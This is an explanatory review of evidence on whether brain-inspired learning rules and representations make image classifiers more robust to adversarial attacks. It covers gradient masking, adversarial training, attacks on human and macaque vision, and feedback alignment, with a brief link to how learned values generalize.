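# Do Brain-Like Learning Rules and Representations Generalize More Robustly? The Evidence, and What It Implies for Learned Values

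## What is being compared and how robustness is measured

People recognize a dog through fog, in a blurred photograph or in a pencil sketch, and faint changes to the pixels rarely make them see a different animal. Artificial neural networks that classify ordinary test photographs almost perfectly often lose accuracy on such images, and an attacker who chooses the pixel changes carefully can drive their accuracy close to zero. Researchers have therefore given networks parts, learning procedures and training data borrowed from neuroscience, to test whether these make the networks more robust. The answer also bears on whether brain-like design would help an AI system keep to its learned goals and standards in unfamiliar situations.

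Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) explain the motive for this research in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for neuroscientists and research funders. They write that humans "perform robustly even under conditions that deviate significantly from prior experiences", and they attribute this to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. The attribution is plausible but very broad. A brain differs from an image classifier in many ways, and finding out which differences matter requires experiments that vary them separately.

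### Three meanings of "brain-like"

A network can be called brain-like because of its learning rule, its architecture, or its representations. The learning rule is the procedure that strengthens or weakens connections during training. The architecture determines which units connect to which, whether signals run backward as well as forward, and whether the first stage imitates the primary visual cortex (V1), where cortical processing of images begins. The representation is the pattern of activity that an image evokes inside the trained network. Researchers compare it with brain recordings, for instance by checking whether pairs of images that evoke similar activity in the network also do so in the brain. They also compare the network's behavior with people's, such as whether it classifies images by shape or by texture and whether it makes errors on the same images.

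A network can have brain-like representations without a brain-like learning rule. The review *Thalamocortical contribution to flexible learning in neural systems* points out that networks trained with the standard, biologically doubtful learning rule still develop internal representations comparable to those in the ventral visual stream of monkeys, the pathway that handles object recognition. Evidence that one kind of resemblance to the brain improves robustness is therefore not evidence that the others do.

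### Backpropagation and the weight transport problem

An image classifier receives a list of pixel brightnesses and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its connection weights, sums the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, such as one that sets negative values to zero. In symbols, layer *i* computes

$$z_i = W_i\,y_{i-1} + b_i, \qquad y_i = \phi(z_i)$$

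where *y* stands for a layer's output, *W* for its table of weights, *b* for a set of constants and *φ* for the nonlinear function. The last layer produces one score per class. A loss function then compares the scores with the correct label and returns a single number, which is large when the network is wrong.

Training needs the gradient of that loss: a list of slopes, one per weight, giving how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Moving every weight a little way against its slope lowers the loss. Measuring the slopes one at a time would take far too long in a network with millions of weights. Backpropagation computes all of them in a single backward sweep, starting from the error at the output:

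$$\delta_i = \left(W_{i+1}^{\top}\,\delta_{i+1}\right)\odot\phi'(z_i), \qquad \Delta W_i = -\eta\,\delta_i\,y_{i-1}^{\top}$$

Here *δ* is the error assigned to each unit, *φ′* is the slope of the nonlinear function, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and *η* sets the step size. A unit's error comes from the errors of the units it feeds, weighted by the strength of its connections to them. Each weight then changes in proportion to the sending unit's activity times the receiving unit's error. Continuing the sweep one step further, to the pixels, gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. Most attacks depend on these slopes, which ordinary training doesn't use.

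Neuroscientists doubt that brains work this way mainly because of the term W⊤, the forward weights used in reverse. Biological synapses carry signals in one direction. If neuron *a* drives neuron *b*, backpropagation would require a separate connection from *b* back to *a* with exactly the same strength, and the two would have to stay equal as both change. This is the weight transport problem, which Stephen Grossberg raised in 1987 and Francis Crick in 1989. Akrout (2019), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks without Weight Transport*, notes that no known biological mechanism keeps the two sets of weights equal. According to *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, two-way connections are more common in the cortex than chance would predict, but they are not always present. A second difficulty, raised in the same review, is that synapses appear to change on the basis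 of local signals, such as the activity of the two neurons they join, whereas a backpropagation update depends on the activity of all the neurons downstream.

Brains probably do not run the textbook backpropagation algorithm, but they may approximate it. *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues, 2016) showed that a network can learn even when errors travel backward through random weights, a scheme now called feedback alignment. *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* adds that forward and backward weights need not match closely, and that agreement in sign matters most. The model of cortical circuits in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* recovers the exact structure of backpropagation from a local rule, though only under idealized assumptions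 such as neurons that respond almost instantly. Any "brain-like learning rule" in these experiments is therefore one of several candidates for how brains learn.

### Adversarial examples and the attacks that find them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. Tests usually limit how much each pixel's value can change, and this limit is called epsilon (ε). When brightness runs from 0 to 1, the common limit of 8/255 lets each pixel change by up to eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Some tests instead limit the overall length of the change (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), which permits large changes to a few pixels. Robust accuracy is the share of images a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack of a particular size, so a figure means little unless both are stated.

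The simplest attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes the slope of the loss *L* with respect to each pixel of the image *x*, whose correct label is *y*, and moves every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

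A classifier that tells handwritten sevens from threes illustrates why this works. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 in all. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score; a positive score means seven and a negative one means three. Suppose every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and each pixel can change by at most ε = 0.1. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, but together the 784 changes lower it by 3.92. If the attacker instead picks each direction at random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically shifts by about √784 × 0.005 = 0.14.

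Suppose the image starts with a score of 2, which the logistic function converts to 88% confidence in "seven". The aligned attack lowers the score to −1.92 and the confidence to 13%. The random change typically moves the confidence by less than two percentage points, even though both alter every pixel by the same amount and would look equally faint to a person.

The attacker's advantage over chance grows with the square root of the number of inputs. It is a factor of 28 for these digits and would be close to 390 for a color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. The full advantage requires changing every pixel in the right direction. An attacker with the correct sign on only 60% of the 784 pixels shifts the score by 0.78 instead of 3.92. The poor gradient makes the attack four fifths weaker, even though the classifier is as fragile as before.

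Real classifiers behave much like the toy one. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear model that distinguished threes from sevens, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network they trained on images with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, as one would expect if random noise mostly cancels out. They attributed this vulnerability to networks behaving too much like linear functions, but that explanation is at best incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks respond markedly more nonlinearly along the FGSM direction than along random directions.

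If the slopes change along the way, one large step is a crude attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size *α* and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

The correction Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended in different places but at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD has been the default test since.

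FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks, which use the model's weights and gradients, while black-box attacks don't. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute network and tries them on the target, which often works because different networks tend to fail on the same examples. Other black-box attacks query the target repeatedly and observe its output. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout (2021), in *Benchmarking the Accuracy and Robustness of Feedback Alignment Algorithms*, describe two that recur in work on brain-like networks. The Square attack tries square-shaped changes at random positions, and the few-pixel attack changes a handful of pixels by any amount. Black-box attackers should do worse because they know less about the model. Mądry and colleagues' result on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, was consistent with this. Their network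 kept 64% accuracy against black-box attacks and 46% against PGD.

### Gradient masking

An attack can fail either because the model resists it or because the attack received a useless gradient. The second case, called gradient masking or gradient obfuscation, has repeatedly made defenses look robust when they were not. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single leading conference that all claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on masking, and the paper's new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

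Athalye and colleagues traced the useless gradients to three sources. Some defenses contain steps with no usable gradient, such as hard thresholds. Some add randomness, so a gradient computed on one run is wrong for the next. Others repeat a computation many times, which makes gradients shrink to nothing or blow up. Brain-inspired designs can have all three features, because neurons fire in all-or-nothing spikes, respond noisily and are connected in recurrent loops. In networks with separate backward weights, an attacker who uses those weights to compute the gradient for the input pixels also gets the wrong answer. These properties make brain-like networks unusually likely to look robust when they are not.

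There are standard remedies. For a step without a slope, the attacker runs the network normally but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step on the backward sweep. Against randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation. For long loops, the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of variables whose gradients behave. Athalye and colleagues also listed five signs that masking may be at work:

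- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterated one, although the iterated attack is strictly stronger.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no size limit fails to reach 100% success, although an attacker free to repaint the whole image should always win.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
- Raising ε does not raise the success rate.

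Signs of unreliable robustness tests still appear. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on voting systems, describes a network that kept 16% accuracy, when it should have fallen to zero, under an iterated attack that could change every pixel by the full brightness range.

A defense can show none of these five signs and still be less robust than it appears. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) tests one such defense, which injects random noise into a network. At ε = 4/255, on a hundred classes of the photograph collection ImageNet, one version of the noise raised accuracy under PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 runs, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the same network without noise. Any published robust accuracy is therefore best read as an upper limit, because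 a better attack could lower it.

### Adversarial training as the yardstick

Two of the nine defenses that Athalye and colleagues examined did not depend on masking, and both were forms of adversarial training. The idea is to attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct answers to the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a contest between two optimizations:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{|\delta|\le\varepsilon} L_{\theta}(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

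The inner part searches, in practice using PGD, for the perturbation *δ* that raises the loss most while changing no pixel by more than ε. The outer part adjusts the network's weights *θ* to lower this worst-case loss, averaged over the training images. The method does not draw on neuroscience, but it has withstood years of attacks that broke rival defenses, so it is the standard for judging every brain-inspired defense.

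The public leaderboard is RobustBench, which tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four white-box and black-box attacks. Its best-known table covers CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where scores have climbed slowly from the 46% that Mądry and colleagues reached in 2017. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reached 74% with 300 million synthetic training images. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28% by adding a filter to an adversarially trained network. The filter replaces internal signals close to their average with the average itself. The same method reached 44.78% on CIFAR-100 and 62.12% on ImageNet. The filter has zero slope in the range it blocks, which is a known cause of gradient masking. AutoAttack's black-box component offers some protection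 against masking, but the gain of about 1.5 points is still less trustworthy than the earlier 73.71%.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, still ranks the CIFAR-10 record holder, with 75.28% robust accuracy, first among 98 adversarially trained models. That network classifies 93.6% of unattacked images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. The 98 models average 53.4% robust accuracy and 87.5% clean accuracy. It is therefore not unusual for a brain-inspired network to lose clean accuracy, but it has to gain a good deal of robustness in return.

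Adversarial training also takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step take about nine times as much compute, and that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 by scale alone would take 25,000 current chips about 3,000 years. Brain-like designs are appealing in large part because they might provide robustness through structure instead. Bartoldson and colleagues also project that performance will level off near 90%, and in a small test with human observers they found that roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer fit their original labels, so 100% is not the right target.

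*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain-inspired network of coupled oscillators, units that rotate and pull their neighbors toward agreement, trained without any adversarial examples. Its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 is at most 70.59%, which is not a new record but would still be striking for a network trained this way. The network scored higher, 76.63%, under a version of AutoAttack adapted to random networks, which it needs because its oscillators start from random positions. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network, with no knowledge of the oscillators, cut accuracy to 70.59%, which is the second warning sign in the list above. Some of the other checks came out well. Accuracy kept falling as PGD took more steps, and the Square attack did less damage than the white-box attacks. Still, Habibi and colleagues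 acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower the figure further, and an evaluation that counted only images surviving every attack could well do so too.

### Common corruptions, and the step to values

Robustness can also mean tolerance of non-adversarial image corruption. Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10-C apply noise, blur, weather effects and compression to ordinary test images and measure how far accuracy drops. These corruptions are not chosen by searching for the worst case, so gradient masking cannot inflate the scores, but a model that scores well may still fail badly under adversarial attack.

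Value generalization is how the goals or standards a system learned in training carry over to situations unlike those in training. It resembles perception in that both extend a concept beyond a finite set of examples. A classifier has to recognize a dog in a kind of picture that was not in its training data, and a system that has learned to avoid harming people has to recognize harm in a form its training never included. People seem to do both with the same brain. If some feature of the brain's wiring or learning keeps its concepts reliable under blur and noise, it might do the same for concepts such as harm or honesty. Mineault and colleagues express a version of this hope when they call the biological basis of humans' "natural alignment" a promising route to safe AI. But they list robustness, meaning safe responses to unexpected inputs, separately from specification, meaning that a system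 does what its designers intend. The distinction matters because a system can identify everything in a new scene correctly and still pursue the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralization.

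## How robust human and monkey vision is under attack

People who argue for copying the brain assume that brains resist the attacks that defeat networks. For years the main evidence was that adversarial images made for machines looked normal to people. That is a weak test, because the images weren't designed to fool people. Since 2018 researchers have tried harder to fool people and monkeys, and the evidence that brains are robust has weakened.

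These experiments measure the size of a change either as a limit per pixel value (ε) or as an overall length. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, so changing each by ε gives a length of √150,528 × ε, or about 388ε. The common limit of 8/255 therefore corresponds to a length of about 12.

### Images made to fool ordinary networks

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested people under conditions that favored the attack. They designed each perturbation to fool ten networks, which makes it more likely to fool others, and gave the networks an input layer that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. They allowed changes of 32/255, which is four times the common limit and visible on the screen. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast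 noise, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers also added each perturbation upside down, which preserves its contrast and texture but breaks its match with the picture. On two networks outside the original ten, the flipped perturbations changed the answer for fewer than 1.5% of images, while the real attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time.

People made more mistakes on the attacked images than on the flipped controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in what appears to be the same data. Damage to the image could explain some of that increase, so Elsayed and colleagues also ran trials in which both available answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an airplane perturbed toward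 "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. Participants picked the attacker's class more often than chance, which general damage would not produce.

People usually saw the correct class when they had unlimited time. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations but cannot tell from their data which is right. Feedback within the visual system, which needs time to act, may make vision robust. Alternatively, people with time to look may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that attacks on networks without feedback do not produce.

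Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit and shrank the perturbations to between 2/255 and 16/255. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, such as an omelet altered toward "cat" and the same omelet altered toward another class, and chose which looked more like a cat. Across three such experiments with about 390 people each, choices leaned toward the attacker's class by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points. At 2/255, people in the omelet experiment followed the attack on 52% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. A network not used to design the images followed it on 85.3%. When people named what was in a single image, they made few errors even at 16/255.

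So people share some of the networks' sensitivities, but only weakly, and some psychologists doubt even that. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people can often tell which label a machine will give to an adversarial image, though this doesn't show that people make the same mistakes themselves. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) replied that this agreement is weak, varies a lot between people and images, and falls to near chance once the experimenter controls the choice of images and answers. The omelet experiment partly answers this objection, because people chose differently between the same two images depending on the question. But the effect was only two percentage points, which is consistent with the ordinary view that attacks on standard networks don't fool people.

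### Images made with robust networks

Human vision appears less robust when the attacker uses a better model of it. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with perturbations from adversarially trained versions of it. The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal classes. The largest perturbations in the main comparison had a length of 30, equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20/255. Random perturbations of that length do not stop people from recognizing objects, and those from the ordinary network also had little effect.

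Perturbations from a robust network changed people's answers about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular class, people reported that class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result does not depend on the very brief exposures used in 2018. People were still more robust than the networks. Disrupting their answers took a change about twice as large as the one needed to disrupt the answers of a separately trained copy of the robust network.

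A length of 30 allows large changes, though. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* that an attacker allowed a length above about 20 can fool people just by pasting a small object into the picture. Gaziv and colleagues showed that blending in a photograph of the target class had no effect at these sizes, so the changes made using robust networks were much more efficient than blending. But if most people see a cat in the altered picture, and go on seeing it, it has arguably become a picture of a cat. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by treating an unhurried viewer's judgment as the correct answer, which isn't possible when the attack fools unhurried viewers too.

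The same problem makes 100% the wrong target on the standard benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues had three team members classify by eye the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that their best network misclassified. Their accuracy averaged about 64%, and they did considerably better on the unattacked originals. The team counted 727 of the attacked images as invalid because too few of the judges (the three people and GPT-4) could recover the original label. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the network.

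If people also classified correctly the 7,371 images the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%. To score much higher, a model would have to give the original label to pictures in which people see something else. Leaving out the invalid images raises the estimate for people to 96.46% and the network's score to 79.49%, so a gap of about 17 percentage points remains.

The 90% figure is a ceiling for the benchmark, not a measure of the robust accuracy of human vision. As Bartoldson and colleagues note, the attacks targeted the network, not the three judges. The judges were also team members, and three people are a very small sample. The nine-animal experiment suggests that attacks on more robust networks may produce changes that are more meaningful to people. If so, the share of invalid images could grow as models improve, which would lower the ceiling.

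### Attacks on monkey neurons

Recordings from the brain can show effects that a person's choice of label hides. Guo and colleagues attacked 21 recording sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex (IT), a late visual area that represents objects. For each site *i* they wanted to know how far the worst perturbation of a given length ε could move the firing rate *r*:

$$\tilde{s}_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)\right|\right]$$

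Here *x* is an image, *δ* is the perturbation, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary photographs. A score of 1 means the attack moves the response by one standard deviation. Dividing by *σ* makes it possible to compare neurons with the units of an artificial network.

Nobody can compute that maximum for a living neuron, so the researchers fitted an adversarially trained network to the recordings. They then attacked the fitted network using projected gradient descent, showed the resulting images to the monkey, and refitted the network to the new responses, repeating this cycle over six days. For image changes of length 1, which is less than it takes to turn one pixel from black to white, the effect on the neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth. People asked to detect changes of this size were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

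The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the traditional view of the brain. But units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The comparison favored the monkey, because the researchers attacked the network units with full access to their gradients and kept the best of 100 attempts, so a better attack on the neurons could only widen the gap. The attacks could also reverse a site's category preferences. After changes of length 10, pictures from a site's least preferred category made it fire at 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from its most preferred category.

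Guo and colleagues suggest two reasons why perception seems steady even though the neurons behind it are so easily disturbed. Object recognition in primates may not be robust after all, or the brain may correct the errors by pooling many IT neurons or at a later stage. *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) had earlier tested behavior as well as neurons. The team fitted a network to face-selective neurons in monkeys and used it to design image changes that swayed the judgments of both monkeys and people. However, these changes had lengths of 21 to 43 and were clearly visible.

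The most extensive direct measurements so far come from Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*. They tried to shift the joint activity of a group of IT sites, usually about ten at a time, in a chosen direction without otherwise changing it. In three macaques, nearly imperceptible changes to images typically moved activity 2.7 standard deviations in the intended direction, while a site's whole normal range spans about four. The method worked about as well on sequences of image crops that imitated eye movements across a scene. The model predicted that one fixed pattern added to every image would have no net effect, so each image needed its own perturbation.

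Such faint changes can move IT activity very far, which suggests that many different patterns of IT activity go with much the same percept. That would favor the error-correction explanation, but the researchers did not test what the monkeys recognized. For human brains, even the neural effect is uncertain. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025), a study of models fitted to brain scans, describes the effect of targeted noise on real scans as unknown.

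### Why these tests flatter the brain

All the attacks on people and monkeys used a stand-in model, because no one can compute how a person's answer depends on each pixel. The attacker is therefore like the one in the digit example who had only some of the signs right. For small changes of a given length, an attack that follows the stand-in's slopes *h* moves a neuron with slopes *g* only cos *θ* times as far as a fully informed attack would, where *θ* is the angle between *g* and *h*.

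The two sets of slopes can differ widely even when the systems are closely related. *FlyHack* (2026) describes attacks on 50 models of the fly's visual system, each constrained by the fly's wiring diagram. The average cosine between the models' slopes was 0.14, so a single small step designed on one model would have about a seventh of its full effect on another, though attacks that take many steps can do better. An attack with direct access to the slopes needed perturbations about twice as large to make the fly models misjudge the direction of motion as it needed for a conventional network of matched size. Although it targeted models and not a real fly, this is probably the closest anyone has come to a white-box attack on a brain.

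The choice of stand-in matters for real neurons too. *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons* (Prince, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Both predicted the responses of IT neurons to natural photographs about equally well. But images designed with the adversarially trained network were much better at raising or lowering firing by set amounts, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.71 in two macaques, against 0.47 and 0.31 for the ordinary network. A laboratory that had only the ordinary network would have concluded that the neurons were much harder to disturb. A conference abstract, *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*, links such failures to the very fine-grained patterns that some models produce, which affect neurons' firing less.

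An experiment on robust networks suggests roughly how much a system gains when attacks are not aimed at it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated images on which two adversarially trained networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. A network agreed with people about half the time, which is chance, on images aimed at it, and 65% to 72% of the time on images aimed at other networks. The human participants always had the easier task, because none of the images were aimed at them. The paper cites neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte's 2015 suggestion that individual brains may have their own weaknesses, which stay hidden because experimenters can hardly target one observer.

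The measured robustness of a brain is therefore an upper bound on its true robustness. Researchers would not accept that a network is robust if it had been tested only with transfer attacks. Brains also have noise, spikes and loops, which can cause gradient masking in networks. These points do not show that an ideal attack on a person would succeed with tiny changes. Perturbations that transfer easily between ordinary networks barely sway people, which may be because of how the brain computes or because ordinary networks are poor models of it.

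The recordings from IT suggest that copying it could make an ordinary network much more robust, since IT neurons were about ten times steadier than the network's units. But the neurons were no steadier than the units of adversarially trained networks, so there is little reason to expect a copy of IT alone to beat adversarial training. If human vision is more robust than those networks, the advantage probably comes from how the brain combines and interprets IT's signals.

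## Networks trained with feedback alignment

Researchers can avoid the weight transport problem by training a network without copying its forward weights into the backward pass. They can then attack the network to test whether this more brain-like learning rule makes it more robust. In 2019, the first researchers to try this reported almost perfect robustness on handwritten digits. Later researchers traced most of that robustness to the attack, which used the network's random backward weights and therefore didn't follow the true gradient.

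### Four ways to send the error back

Backpropagation and three common substitutes differ only in how the error reaches each layer. In the table, *W* stands for forward weights, *B* for random weights that stay fixed during training, *S* for weights that copy only the signs of *W*⊤, and *δ_N* for the error at the output. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, with each rule, and the last column gives the share of ImageNet photographs it misclassified.

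| Rule | Error at layer *i* | What the backward path copies from the forward weights | ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | $(W_{i+1}^{\top}\delta_{i+1})\odot\phi'(z_i)$ | Exact values | 30.39% |
| Sign-symmetry | $(S_{i+1}\,\delta_{i+1})\odot\phi'(z_i)$ | Signs | 34.97% to 37.21% |
| Feedback alignment | $(B_{i+1}\,\delta_{i+1})\odot\phi'(z_i)$ | Nothing | 85.25% |
| Direct feedback alignment | $(B_i\,\delta_N)\odot\phi'(z_i)$ | Nothing | 82.45% |

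Feedback alignment sends the error back layer by layer, as backpropagation does, but through different weights. Direct feedback alignment also uses different weights, but sends the output error straight to every layer. Sign-symmetry is a compromise, because a brain that used it would still have to match the signs of its feedback synapses to those of its forward synapses. In its three versions, the feedback weights all have the same size, have random sizes that stay fixed, or have random sizes that change after every update.

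### Why random feedback can teach a network

Lillicrap and colleagues noticed that during training the forward weights drift toward the random feedback weights, which makes the errors arriving through the random weights more and more useful. Robertson and Koyejo (2024), in *Implicit Regularization in Feedback Alignment Learning Mechanisms for Neural Networks*, give a mathematical account of this. If the weights change in very small steps, the loss *L* changes at the rate

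$$\frac{dL}{dt} = -\cos\omega\;\lVert\nabla L\rVert\;\lVert\tilde{\nabla} L\rVert$$

where ∇*L* is the true gradient, ∇̃*L* is the substitute that the random feedback produces, and *ω* is the angle between them. The loss falls whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. A poor substitute therefore slows learning down without stopping it.

Their main result concerns where a favorable angle comes from. Take one hidden unit, with incoming weights *u*, outgoing weights *v*, and random weights *r* that bring the error back to it. Throughout training,

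$$v\cdot r \;-\; v_0\cdot r \;=\; \tfrac12\lVert u\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert u_0\rVert^2$$

where the subscript 0 marks the starting values. The proof is short for a unit that passes positive sums on unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, in a network without added constants. Let *a* be the unit's inputs, *y* its output, and *e* the errors in the next layer. The outgoing weights change in proportion to −*y e*, so *v·r* changes in proportion to −*y*(*r·e*). While the unit is active, its incoming weights change in proportion to −(*r·e*)*a*, so half their squared length changes in proportion to −(*r·e*)(*u·a*). But *u·a* equals *y*, so the two quantities change by the same amount. While the unit is silent, neither changes.

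Incoming weights usually start small and grow as the network learns. The outgoing weights *v* then have to turn toward the feedback weights *r*, so the error that arrives through *r* comes to resemble the one backpropagation would have sent through *v*.

This process stalls in deep networks. In *Overcoming Rank Collapse in Feedback Alignment*, Boeshertz, Pascanu and Clopath (2026) trained networks with one to four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10 images. In the four-layer network, the agreement between the feedback-alignment gradient and the true one rose early in training, then levelled off. They also measured how many different directions 100 successive gradients covered. With backpropagation they covered close to the maximum of 100, but with feedback alignment the number ended at about 12, so training kept pushing the weights in the same few directions.

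An optimizer that makes all directions of each update equally strong raised the four-layer network's accuracy from 58.3% to 69.8%. On ImageNet, Boeshertz and colleagues combined it with batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activity, and raised the accuracy of AlexNet, an older network, from 0.1% to 20.2%. Random guessing among ImageNet's thousand classes would score 0.1%. Feedback alignment is improving but is still far from producing a good ImageNet classifier.

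### The first robustness result

Akrout started from the observation that feedback alignment produces poor gradients. In two standard deep networks, the angle between the feedback-alignment gradient and the true gradient stays above 80 degrees for most layers. Adversarial attacks also require gradients, so a network that produces only poor ones might be hard to attack.

The test used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and three white-box attacks: FGSM, a ten-step attack equivalent to PGD, and a ten-step attack that also accumulates past gradients. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the network trained with feedback alignment kept 98% accuracy under attack, compared with 0.03% for the network trained with backpropagation. On CIFAR-10, the feedback-alignment network lost accuracy as the perturbation size ε grew, but more slowly than the backpropagation network. Akrout described the result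 as "actual robustness".

Other results in the same paper make that robustness hard to believe. Akrout computed the attacks on the feedback-alignment network by sending the error back through its random feedback weights. Adversarial examples made using the backpropagation network fooled the feedback-alignment network on both datasets. Attacks made using a different network thus worked better than attacks made with full access to the target, which is a standard sign of gradient masking.

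The digit result is also implausibly good. Accuracy stayed at around 97% up to ε = 1, and the attack failed against both the feedback-alignment network and the backpropagation network. At ε = 1, an attacker can turn any image into any other, and even random noise would ruin a handwritten digit. The most likely explanation is that the attack barely changed the images, which could happen if the gradient was exactly zero at most pixels. The sign function then returns zero, leaving those pixels unchanged.

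### Why an attack through random feedback is nearly blind

Even when the attack does change every pixel, it has little idea which way to push. Suppose training has gone perfectly, so that the random feedback delivers exactly the right error *δ*₁ to the first layer. The attacker still has to take one more step, from the first layer to the pixels. The true slopes *g* and the ones that the random pathway supplies are

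$$g = W_1^{\top}\delta_1, \qquad \tilde g = B_1\,\delta_1$$

Training never uses *B*₁, because updating the first layer's weights requires only that layer's error and the pixel values, not an error for the pixels themselves. Nothing in training therefore aligns *W*₁ with *B*₁. Robertson and Koyejo's conservation law gives no reason to expect alignment here either, since it relates a unit's alignment to the growth of its incoming weights, and pixels have no incoming weights.

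The attacker moves each pixel *k* by ε in the direction of the sign of *g̃*. For small ε the loss changes by about

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_k g_k\,\mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_k)$$

If the entries of *B*₁ are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, each sign is random and independent of *g*. The average change in the loss is then zero, and its typical size is ε times the square root of the sum of the squared entries of *g*. An attacker who knew *g* would raise the loss by ε times the sum of their absolute values. On a digit of 784 pixels, that is up to 28 times as much, the same ratio as between the aligned and random changes in the earlier example of sevens and threes. Taking many small steps hardly helps, because every step uses the same *B*₁.

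Convolutional layers complicate this a little because they apply the same small filter at every position, so the coin tosses for different pixels are no longer independent. The average effect is still zero, since *B*₁ and −*B*₁ are equally likely and swapping them reverses the attack. But a lucky or unlucky draw now affects every image in the test set, so a single trained network can look unusually weak or strong.

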